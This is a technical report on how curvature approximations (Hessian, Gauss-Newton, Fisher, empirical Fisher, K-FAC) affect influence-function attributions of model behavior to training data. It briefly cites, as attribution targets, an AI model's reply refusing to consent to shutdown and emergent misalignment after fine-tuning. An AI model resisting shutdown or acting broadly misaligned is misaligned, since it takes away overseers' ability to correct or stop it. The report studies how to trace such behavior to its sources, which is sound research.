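# How curvature approximations change influence-function attributions of model behavior to training data

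## What an influence function computes and why it needs curvature

Training data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a chosen behavior of the trained model. The behavior can be as specific as one wrong label on an image or as diffuse as emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that a language model may show after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) on narrow bad data such as wrong career advice. Influence functions are among the most widely studied ways to compute these scores. They come from robust statistics, where Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated influence as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, the rate at which an estimate changes when the data shift slightly. Koh and Liang (2017) applied the idea to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions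 via Influence Functions*. Their formula contains a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Computing this matrix exactly is infeasible for large models, so practical methods use a simpler approximation.

### From a missing example to a formula

A training example $z$ is a single item, such as a labeled image or a passage of text. The model has parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, and a loss $L(z,\theta)$ that measures how badly the model does on $z$. For a language model, the loss is the negative log-probability of the text, summed over its tokens (words or pieces of words). The goal of training is to find parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss $J(\theta)$ over all $n$ examples. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ contains, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as that parameter increases.

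The query is the behavior an investigator wants to trace, written as a single number $f(\theta)$. Koh and Liang used the loss on a test image. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used the log-probability of a specific completion after a given prompt, such as a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. A general disposition is harder to write as a single number because no single reply defines it. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) offer one method in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution. The method samples several replies to a prompt, has a second language model grade how strongly each one shows the behavior, and combines the graded replies into one gradient.

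Leave-one-out retraining directly measures how the model would behave if a training example $z$ had been left out. It removes $z$, trains the model again, and compares $f$ before and after. This takes one training run per example, which is impractical for a dataset of a million documents.

The influence function avoids retraining by turning deletion into a smooth change of weight. Give one example $z_m$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and let the optimum move:

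$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this returns the trained parameters $\theta^*$. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the example has dropped out of the average altogether. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this holds for every $\epsilon$:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. The first term gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}$, where $H = \nabla^2 J(\theta^*)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The second term gives the training gradient, because whatever else the product rule produces still carries a factor of $\epsilon$ and vanishes. Solving for the parameter shift,

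$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

The chain rule passes this shift on to the query, and multiplying by $-1/n$ turns added weight into removal:

$$f(\text{without } z_m) - f(\theta^*) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

So the score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. Authors usually drop the factor $1/n$ because it is the same for every example. Sign conventions vary between papers and are worth checking. If $f$ is a loss, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example supported the behavior. If $f$ is a log-probability, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the log-probability, so the example opposed the behavior. Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight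 to an example instead of removing it.

We can check the approximation's accuracy by hand when the model is a single number $\theta$ fitted to $n$ data points with squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, so that $\theta^*$ is their mean. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient at $\theta^*$ is $\theta^* - z$, so the formula predicts that removing $z$ changes the mean by $(\theta^* - z)/n$. The true change is $(\theta^* - z)/(n-1)$. With a thousand data points, the two differ by 0.1%.

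### What the inverse does

Without the Hessian, each example's score would be the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, a small training step that lowers the loss on $z_m$ also lowers the loss on the query. But the dot product ignores every other training example. When the model is retrained without $z_m$, its parameters settle at values that fit the remaining data, and the loss on those data rises much more steeply in some directions in parameter space than in others. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of $z_m$.

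Eigenvalues and eigenvectors make this precise. Picture the loss around the trained parameters as a long valley, with steep walls on two sides and an almost level floor. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are the perpendicular axes of this landscape (across the valley and along it), and each one's eigenvalue states how sharply the loss curves in that direction. A large eigenvalue means a steep wall and a small one a flat floor. In a network there is one such direction per parameter. If the query gradient has component $q_i$ along the $i$-th eigenvector, the training gradient has component $g_i$, and the eigenvalue is $\mu_i$, then the score is

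$$\sum_i \frac{q_i\, g_i}{\mu_i}.$$

Dividing by the eigenvalue enlarges whatever the two gradients share along flat directions and shrinks what they share along steep ones.

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian can change how training examples rank. Suppose the Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 in two directions, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (3, 0.1), nearly all of it in the steep direction, and example B has gradient (0.5, 0.4). The plain dot products are 3.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so A looks more than three times as important. With the inverse Hessian, A scores 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 and B scores 0.05 + 4.0 = 4.05, so B ranks first. The rest of the data hold the parameters in place along the steep direction, so A's large gradient there has little effect, while B's smaller gradient has more effect because much of it lies in the flat direction, where the parameters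 move easily.

Koh and Liang showed the same thing on real data, with a logistic regression (a linear classifier) that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative. Without the inverse Hessian, the sign of an example's score therefore depends only on its label. Every training 7 appears to help the model recognize a test 7, and every training 1 appears to hurt. With the full formula, many training 7s are harmful to the test 7 because the model treats them as very unlike it. In this small case, leaving out curvature gives these images the wrong sign and so leads to the wrong choice of which images to delete.

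### Why nobody inverts the exact matrix

The obvious obstacle to using the Hessian is its size. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and according to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries and take up around 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

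An iterative solver can approximate $H^{-1}\nabla f$ without storing the Hessian. It repeatedly multiplies the Hessian by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much compute as a gradient. Each query needs only one solution, which can be reused for every training example. Koh and Liang used this method. But the solvers often need thousands of steps, as Grosse and colleagues point out, and that is a large part of why work on language models has turned to simpler matrices that are easy to invert.

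Even with unlimited memory, inverting the Hessian would be a problem. A network with more parameters than its data can determine has directions in which the loss hardly changes. The Hessian's eigenvalues in those directions are zero or close to it, and the formula divides by them. A zero eigenvalue makes the Hessian singular, so it has no inverse, while near-zero eigenvalues let tiny errors in the gradients swamp the scores. Small networks have this problem too. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, computed exact Hessians for small networks that classify 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, and found them typically singular or nearly so.

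Negative eigenvalues are worse. The derivation assumed a minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction, but developers usually stop training before the parameters reach one, so the loss may still curve downward in some directions. Dividing by an eigenvalue of −0.01 multiplies that direction's contribution by a hundred and reverses its sign. The result can't describe how a minimum moves, because the parameters aren't at one. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that for modern networks the Hessian is singular or indefinite (with eigenvalues of both signs) and that the classical formula is undefined.

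The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before inversion, so that each direction contributes $q_i g_i/(\mu_i + \lambda)$. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a network whose Hessian had negative eigenvalues. Damping makes zero eigenvalues positive, and negative ones too if $\lambda$ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ to the training objective, so the damped estimate describes retraining that stays close to the model's current parameters.

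The amount of damping is therefore also a choice about curvature. In the example above, $\lambda = 10$ brings A to 0.16 and B to 0.06, so A ranks first again. As $\lambda$ grows, the eigenvalues matter less and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product. Hong and colleagues avoided damping because this effect would have biased their comparison between matrices. Instead, they discarded every eigenvalue smaller than $10^{-4}$ in magnitude. A cutoff also affects the scores, because it removes the contribution of a perfectly flat direction, which under damping is $q_i g_i/\lambda$ and can be large.

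### How to check an attribution

The most direct way to check an influence estimate is to remove the training example and retrain. Koh and Liang took a test image that their logistic regression had misclassified, picked the 500 training images with the largest influence scores out of 55,000, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They repeated this for a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, using the 100 highest-scoring images, and found a correlation of 0.86. The network test was easier to pass because each retraining started from the already trained parameters rather than from scratch. Bae and colleagues found a good match for logistic regression but a poor one for multilayer networks, which break several of the formula's assumptions.

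Leave-one-out is also a noisy benchmark. Removing a single example usually changes a network very little, and random initialization and data order can hide that change because they make even training runs on identical data differ. Removing many examples at once gives a larger signal.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) built the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on this idea in *TRAK*. To compute it, researchers draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and measure each model's output on the query. They predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements. It is 1 when the two orders match, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Published figures average the LDS over many queries.

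An invented case with four training examples shows the arithmetic. The query is the log-probability of an unwanted answer, and a method scores the examples 4 (A), 2 (B), 1 (C) and −3 (D). A positive score means the example makes the answer more likely. There are six ways to keep two of the four examples.

| Examples kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Measured rank |
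|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | −1.0 | 1 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | −1.4 | 3 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | −1.9 | 4 |
| A, D | 1 | 4 | −1.3 | 2 |
| B, D | −1 | 5 | −2.2 | 6 |
| C, D | −2 | 6 | −2.0 | 5 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 8. Spearman's formula gives $1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.77$, which is the LDS for this query.

Only the order counts, so doubling all the scores would change nothing. This helps because summed influence scores tend to underestimate the true effect of a group, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) report in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. The evaluation requires retraining many models, and Park and colleagues put the number at 100 to 500. To average out the noise of training, Hong and colleagues trained 50 models with different random seeds on each of 100 subsets, or 5,000 models for every setting they studied. That was feasible because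 their training set had only 1,617 tiny images.

A high LDS does not guarantee that the most influential documents are ranked highest. If the effects of examples are additive, the correlation across random subsets is close to the correlation between estimated and true effects over the whole training set. Ten examples have little influence on that correlation unless their effects are much larger than all the others. Scores that are right on average may be enough for removing the worst tenth of a dataset, but identifying one document as the origin of a behavior requires more accurate individual scores.

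Precision at $k$ measures this second ability. It is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring examples that are true sources of the behavior, so three true sources among the top ten give a precision at 10 of 0.3. (Recall at $k$ is the share of all true sources that appear in the top $k$.) The experimenter has to know the true sources in advance. To arrange this in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that their filters matched to a given grammatical construction. They then kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

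Their results show that the two abilities can differ widely. In the large majority of their comparisons, sentences with the construction scored higher on average than other sentences, yet precision at 10 was 86 percent for one construction and only 30 percent for another. Precision can be low despite the higher average because they scored five million sentences at a time. If one percent of those were true sources, just ten unusually high scores among the other 4.95 million could fill the top ten. The precision measure may also be flawed, because it counts a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" as a miss for lacking the reflexive pronoun in "the boy hurt himself", although that sentence may well have helped the model learn the pattern.

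Even when nobody knows which training examples produced a behavior, researchers can test an attribution method by deleting the examples it ranks highest (or lowest), retraining, and measuring the behavior again. The test needs a control because deleting any large share of the data will change a model somewhat. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on text that included hazardous biology, and scored every token by its contribution to the model's performance on a biosecurity test. Removing the top-scoring 10 percent of tokens and retraining raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 percent. Their scores came from differentiating through the entire training run, not from an influence function, so the result illustrates the removal test but isn't evidence for any particular curvature matrix.

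To compare two curvature matrices, an experimenter would have to delete the training examples ranked highest under each matrix and retrain the model once for each set. The comparison can be informative only to the extent that the two sets differ. If they share nine examples out of ten, the two retrained models will probably behave similarly, regardless of which matrix is closer to the true Hessian.

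## Gauss-Newton, Fisher and empirical Fisher matrices

Most practical replacements for the Hessian start by dropping part of it. A network turns parameters into outputs, and a loss function turns outputs into a single number. The training loss can therefore curve because the loss function curves as the outputs change, or because the outputs themselves curve as the parameters change. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first kind. The Fisher matrix is defined separately, in terms of gradients, but it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for the usual loss of classifiers and language models. The empirical Fisher differs from the Fisher only in where the labels come from, but this can change the matrix a lot. The names can mislead readers, because several attribution methods compute an empirical Fisher that their developers call Gauss-Newton.

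### Splitting the Hessian in two

Let $u_i(\theta)$ be the network's outputs for training example $i$. In a classifier these are the logits, one unnormalized score per class, which a softmax function converts into probabilities. A language model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the chain rule twice to the average loss gives

$$H = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i D_i^\top \Lambda_i D_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k r_{ik}\,\nabla^2 u_{ik}}_{R}.$$

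Here $D_i$ is the Jacobian, which holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. $\Lambda_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $r_{ik}$ is the first derivative of the loss with respect to output $k$. For squared loss $\tfrac12(u-y)^2$, $r_{ik}$ is the prediction minus the target. For cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability of the correct label), it is the predicted probability of class $k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct class. $\nabla^2 u_{ik}$ holds the second derivatives of output $k$ with respect to the parameters.

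$G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $R$ is the residual. If the network were linear in its parameters, every $\nabla^2 u_{ik}$ would be zero and $G$ would equal the Hessian $H$. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the difference between $H$ and $G$ in the general case. If the curvature of every output is at most $\beta$ in magnitude in every direction, then $H$ and $G$ differ in any direction by at most $\beta$ times the average of $\sum_k |r_{ik}|$ over the training examples.

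So $R$ is small if the model fits nearly every training example, since each $r_{ik}$ is then close to zero. Reaching a minimum doesn't guarantee a small $R$, because the examples' gradients only have to average to zero there. Language models rarely fit their pretraining text this closely, as most sentences could continue in several ways. But their residuals can still cancel. If each label follows a given input as often as the model predicts, the values of $r_{ik}$ for that input average to zero, and the input contributes nothing to $R$.

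$R$ is also small if the network is nearly linear in its parameters. Hong and colleagues give the example of very wide networks, which stay close to a linear approximation throughout training if the initialization is suitable and the learning rate is small.

With piecewise-linear activations, the residual vanishes within each layer but can remain between layers. The most common such activation, ReLU, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Hong and colleagues give the example of a two-layer network with one weight per layer, $u = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$. With either weight fixed, the output is linear in the other except at ReLU's kink, so the second derivative with respect to each weight is zero. When the unit is active, however, the output is $w_1 w_2 x$, so the mixed derivative is $x$. A method that keeps only the within-layer blocks of the Hessian therefore adds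 no further error by switching to Gauss-Newton in such a network. Most current language models use smooth activations, for which this is not exactly true.

Numbers show what goes missing. Take $x = w_1 = w_2 = 1$, so the output is 1, and let the target be 0.5 under squared loss. Then $r = 0.5$ and

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}1&1.5\\1.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

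The Hessian has eigenvalues 2.5 and −0.5, while $G$ has 2 and 0. The loss curves downward in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other equally, but $G$ has zero curvature there. If the target were 1.5 instead, the Hessian's eigenvalues would be 1.5 and 0.5, and $G$ would be unchanged. An influence score based on $G$ would use the same curvature in both cases, and how much the direction where $G$ is flat counts would depend on the damping.

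Losing the negative curvature is usually an advantage. With a convex loss, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible. The damping is still needed because each example can add only as many independent directions as the network has outputs, and the remaining directions have eigenvalue zero. Hong and colleagues caution that the preference for $G$ comes from optimization, where stable steps matter most. $R$ may still matter for an influence function, which is supposed to predict how the actual network responds to a change in its data.

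### The Fisher matrix: labels drawn from the model

The Fisher matrix needs only first derivatives. For each training input $x_i$, draw a label $\hat y$ from the model's own predicted distribution, compute the gradient of its log-probability, multiply that vector by its transpose to get a matrix (the outer product), and average:

$$F = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x_i)}\!\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(\hat y|x_i)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\hat y|x_i)^\top\right].$$

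In a language model, this means keeping the real text as context and drawing a new next token at each position.

For cross-entropy loss, $F$ equals $G$. Write $\pi_i$ for the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_{\hat y}$ for the vector with a 1 at the drawn label and zeros elsewhere. The loss gradient for that label is $D_i^\top(\pi_i - e_{\hat y})$. The Jacobian doesn't depend on the label, so it moves outside the average, leaving

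$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[(\pi_i - e_{\hat y})(\pi_i - e_{\hat y})^\top\right] = \mathrm{diag}(\pi_i) - \pi_i\pi_i^\top,$$

the covariance matrix of the random vector $e_{\hat y}$, whose mean is $\pi_i$. To get $\Lambda_i$, differentiate $\pi_i - e_y$ with respect to the logits. The label term is constant, and the derivative of the softmax is again $\mathrm{diag}(\pi_i) - \pi_i\pi_i^\top$. The two matrices are the same, so $F = G$.

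The proof works because the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits doesn't depend on which label is correct. Squared loss has the same property, but here drawing a label means adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the network's prediction.

Averaging over every possible label would take a lot of compute for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but sampling one label per input from the model's predicted distribution gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues warn against using the most likely label instead of a sampled one. With squared loss, the most likely target is the model's prediction, so every gradient is zero, which makes the estimated matrix zero.

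### The empirical Fisher: labels taken from the data

The empirical Fisher replaces the drawn label with the one in the training data:

$$\tilde F = \frac1n\sum_i \nabla L(z_i,\theta)\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta)^\top.$$

The empirical Fisher is convenient for attribution because the influence formula already requires $\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$ for every training example it scores, and these gradients can also be used to compute the matrix. Kunstner and colleagues point out that estimating the Fisher with one sampled label per example takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher. That is true when starting from scratch, but if the training gradients are already stored, only the Fisher requires another round of gradients.

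(Statisticians often use the name "empirical Fisher" for the matrix $F$ above, because it relies on observed inputs.)

Logistic regression shows how much the Fisher and empirical Fisher can differ. The model gives label 1 the probability $p$, computed from a linear function of the input $x$, and the label $y$ is 0 or 1. Because the logit is linear in the parameters, the Hessian's residual term is zero, and the Hessian, Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices are all equal. Each example adds $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ to them. Its loss gradient is $(p-y)x$, so it adds the same outer product to the empirical Fisher, but with weight $(p-y)^2$.

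| Probability the model gives to the observed label | Weight in the Fisher, $p(1-p)$ | Weight in the empirical Fisher, $(p-y)^2$ | Empirical Fisher weight ÷ Fisher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 99 |

The Fisher and empirical Fisher give an example the same weight when the model assigns equal probability to the possible labels. Otherwise, the empirical Fisher gives too little weight to examples the model predicts well and too much to those it predicts poorly.

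These errors can cancel over many examples. Suppose the model gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 for a large group of similar inputs, and 90% of them have label 1. The average weight in the empirical Fisher is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$, which equals the Fisher weight. If only 60% have label 1, the average is 0.33, nearly four times too large. If the model has memorized its data and gives every observed label a probability of 0.99, the average is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the Fisher weight, which is then 0.0099.

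Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant wouldn't change the ranking of training examples, at least without damping, but an error that varies by direction can. The empirical Fisher overstates curvature along the gradients of badly predicted examples, so applying its inverse shrinks the part of the query's gradient that overlaps with theirs. Mislabeled or out-of-character documents are often badly predicted, and they are also what someone tracing an unwanted behavior hopes to find. The distortion can be large enough to reverse a ranking.

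Damping causes another problem in a memorizing model. As the training gradients shrink, $\tilde F$ shrinks with their squares, while the damping $\lambda$ stays fixed. Once $\lambda$ is much larger than the eigenvalues of $\tilde F$, the ranking is close to that of the plain gradient dot product.

### The case against the empirical Fisher

Kunstner and colleagues wrote about optimization, where an optimizer multiplies each gradient by an inverse curvature matrix before taking a step. The influence formula also multiplies a gradient by an inverse curvature matrix, and much of their argument therefore applies to influence functions.

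They respond to two defenses of the empirical Fisher. One is that it is a Gauss-Newton matrix. $G$ depends on how one divides the computation into an inner function, which is treated as linear, and an outer function, whose curvature is kept. Usually the inner function is the network and the outer function is the loss. If the inner function instead outputs the probability of the observed label, and the outer function is only the negative logarithm, the formula for $G$ gives exactly $\tilde F$.

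Kunstner and colleagues accept this algebra but reject the conclusion. Gauss-Newton is appealing because the residual it discards disappears when the model fits its data. That requires the slope of the outer function to reach zero, but the outer function here is the logarithm, whose slope is never zero for a probability between 0 and 1. With squared loss, for example, the Fisher approaches the Hessian as the fit becomes perfect, while the empirical Fisher approaches zero. Kunstner and colleagues therefore propose tightening the definition of Gauss-Newton to exclude this way of splitting the loss.

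The other defense is that the two matrices converge when the model fits well. This is true if some parameter setting reproduces the true label distribution and there is enough data to find it. Kunstner and colleagues consider both conditions unlikely in machine learning. A simple model can't represent the true distribution, and a very flexible one may memorize its training set before finding it.

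A model's accuracy does not show whether the conditions hold. In their logistic-regression examples, with 1,000 points each, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation for a correctly specified model that classified 73% of points correctly, but a poor one for misspecified models that classified at least 85% correctly.

They also used both matrices for optimization on small standard datasets. The empirical Fisher worked well on one classification task, but on a regression task with Boston housing data, its steps pointed almost opposite to the Fisher's. This is weaker evidence about attribution, because the comparison covered training steps, including early ones far from any minimum, while attribution normally uses a trained model.

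How much the objection matters for a language model probably depends on its training. A model that has seen each document in a huge corpus only once or twice can't have memorized most of it, and its predicted probabilities may be close to the actual frequencies of the next token, which favors the empirical Fisher. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of bad advice may be closer to the memorizing case after several passes over them.

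Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on the empirical Fisher succeed in practice, but suggest that this is because the matrix measures gradient noise rather than curvature. The matrix is the second moment of the individual gradients, so dividing by it shrinks the directions in which gradients vary most between examples. They call the matrix's name "a fateful historical misnomer". This shrinking could be useful in attribution even if it has nothing to do with curvature, because much of the variation between documents comes from length, formatting and other features that matter little to the investigator.

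### Which attribution methods use which matrix

Gradient similarity replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. Grosse and colleagues approximated the Gauss-Newton matrix for large language models, using labels drawn from the model. Most methods that store compressed gradients use the empirical Fisher or a related matrix.

TRAK is derived differently from the other methods. Park and colleagues begin with a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, whose matrix has the correct weights $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. To apply it to a network, they treat the network as linear around its trained parameters and use gradients of the margin, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than of the loss, as the inputs of the regression. They then use random projection to compress the gradients to a manageable number of dimensions.

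Park and colleagues found that the weights made little difference to the estimates, so they dropped them. Every example therefore has weight 1 in TRAK's matrix, which for a classifier is neither the Fisher nor the empirical Fisher. It doesn't give surprising examples extra weight, as the empirical Fisher does, but it gives confidently predicted ones far more weight than the Fisher would.

LoGra, a 2024 method for language models, compresses each layer's gradient by multiplying it on both sides by small projection matrices. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) describe in *LoRIF* how LoGra and similar methods then form $\mathcal{G}^\top \mathcal{G} + \lambda I$, where each row of $\mathcal{G}$ is the compressed gradient of one training example. They call this a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, but in this report's terms it is an empirical Fisher, because the gradients are of the training loss with observed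 labels. Their method, LoRIF, keeps the same matrix but stores only its largest components.

DataInf also uses the empirical Fisher, according to Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*. Its developers tested it mainly on models fine-tuned through small added matrices. DataInf takes a further shortcut by averaging the inverses of the examples' damped gradient outer products instead of inverting their average. Each damped outer product has a simple closed-form inverse, so there is no large matrix to invert. But the two results are not generally equal, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe the swap as heuristic.

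TrackStar builds its matrix in several steps, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed for searching an entire pretraining corpus:

1. For each training passage, sum the loss gradients of all its tokens. For a query, include only the tokens of the completion.
2. Divide each entry by the square root of its typical squared size, which the optimizer has already estimated during training. Both the training gradient and the query gradient go through this step, so their product is divided by the full squared size. This amounts to using the diagonal of an empirical Fisher.
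3. Compress the result by random projection into 16 blocks of 4,096 numbers, each covering the attention weights or the other weights of a group of neighboring layers.
4. Within each block, average the outer products of these compressed gradients to get a matrix $R_{\text{train}}$. Do the same for the queries to get $R_{\text{eval}}$.
5. Mix them as $w R_{\text{eval}} + (1-w) R_{\text{train}}$, multiply every compressed gradient by the inverse square root of the mixture, and scale it to length 1. The score is the dot product of two such vectors.

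Applying the inverse square root to both gradients is equivalent to putting the full inverse between them, apart from the scaling to length 1. It also lets the developer process and store each training gradient once and reuse it for every query.

Chang and colleagues added the query matrix because, with $R_{\text{train}}$ alone, their method kept returning passages that resembled the wording of the prompts. Their queries about a given relation shared a template, such as "is located in the following country". The template contributes a large component to every query gradient and therefore to $R_{\text{eval}}$, so dividing by the mixture of the two matrices suppresses it. Using $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone would have inflated components that are rare among the queries, and with few queries the matrix might have had no inverse.

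They chose $w$ so that the query matrix dominated in roughly the 1,000 largest of 65,536 components. This gave $w = 0.90$ for searches over single Wikipedia sentences and $w = 0.99$ for a web corpus, whose longer passages have larger gradients and so a larger $R_{\text{train}}$.

The mixture no longer estimates the training loss's curvature, because it depends on the investigator's queries. This could be a problem when the target is a disposition. If every query is a misaligned reply, the component the queries share may include the misalignment, which the mixture would then suppress along with the prompt's wording. Chang and colleagues note that any set of examples, not only the queries, can supply the second matrix and so define what to suppress. Ordinary replies to the same prompts would be safer here, since they share the wording but not the misalignment.

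### A direct comparison in diffusion models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the Gauss-Newton matrix with the empirical Fisher while holding the rest of the method fixed. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. In training, the developer adds random noise to an image and the network learns to predict that noise under squared loss. The Gauss-Newton matrix for this loss doesn't contain the true noise. To estimate this matrix, they drew targets from a Gaussian centered on the network's prediction. For the empirical Fisher, they used the added noise as the target.

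Both matrices were too large to invert, so each was approximated with K-FAC, which replaces a layer's block with a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, or with EK-FAC, which also re-estimates the eigenvalues. Both approximations have two variants because these networks apply the same weights at many positions in an image. "Expand" treats the positions as separate cases, and "reduce" adds them up first. The table gives the linear datamodeling score in percent for models trained on two classes of small photographs, with the best damping for each method.

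| Approximation | Gauss-Newton (targets drawn from the model) | Empirical Fisher (targets from the data) |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, expand | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| K-FAC, expand | 20.6 | 17.6 |
| K-FAC, reduce | 7.5 | 6.2 |

Gauss-Newton did slightly better in every row. The 1.5-point gap for EK-FAC could be partly chance, since the standard errors were about 0.9 points. Re-estimating the eigenvalues improved results by 6 to 8 points, and choosing "expand" over "reduce" improved them by at least 11 points with K-FAC.

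Mlodozeniec and colleagues didn't find the small gap surprising, because in the "expand" variants the two matrices differ only in their targets. These variants also avoid another weakness of the plain empirical Fisher, which adds up an image's gradients before taking the outer product, so each image contributes only one direction to the matrix. Diffusion is also a fairly mild test, because a network can't fully predict random noise, so its training gradients don't vanish as they can in a model that has memorized its labels.

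A version of TRAK adapted to diffusion models uses the plain empirical Fisher, with random projection instead of K-FAC. It scored 10.3% on the same task, against 26.7% for EK-FAC with Gauss-Newton. Judging by the table, the choice of labels explains only a small part of the gap. The TRAK variant was also much more sensitive to damping. At a default value, its score fell to 1.3%, while EK-FAC stayed at 26.2%. This matters in practice because tuning the damping requires retraining many models, which few investigators have the resources to do.

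A removal test gave the same ordering. Deleting the 10% of training images that EK-FAC ranked highest for a generated image, then retraining, raised the loss on that image by 0.0044 on average, compared with 0.0031 for TRAK's top 10% and 0.0022 for a random 10%.

An empirical Fisher can score higher after a change that has no justification as an approximation to the Hessian, so a better score does not necessarily mean a better matrix. In earlier work on diffusion models, Zheng and colleagues replaced the true noise with zero when computing TRAK's gradients, which makes the loss theoretically wrong. In the comparison by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, this version scored 20.9%, about twice as much as TRAK with the correct loss. The replacement changes both the empirical Fisher and the gradients being compared, but it would not change a Gauss-Newton matrix.

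## K-FAC and EK-FAC

Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix makes the inverse better behaved but no easier to store, because the two matrices have the same number of entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) is a common way to shrink the Gauss-Newton matrix. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) lists attribution among K-FAC's later uses, alongside pruning and merging networks. K-FAC makes two successive approximations, and EK-FAC partly corrects the second.

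### Separating the layers

Grouping the parameters by layer divides the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ into blocks. The diagonal blocks describe curvature within one layer, and the others describe how two layers interact. The block for layers $\ell$ and $m$ is the average of $D_\ell^\top \Lambda D_m$ over the training examples, where $D_\ell$ is the part of the Jacobian for layer $\ell$'s weights and $\Lambda$ is the loss's curvature in the outputs. Hong and colleagues explain that a cross-layer block is large when changes to the two layers move the outputs in similar ways. K-FAC sets every cross-layer block to zero. The remaining matrix can then be inverted one layer at a time, and each layer's block is much smaller than $G$.

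The earlier two-weight ReLU network, again with both weights and the input equal to 1, shows what this loses:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

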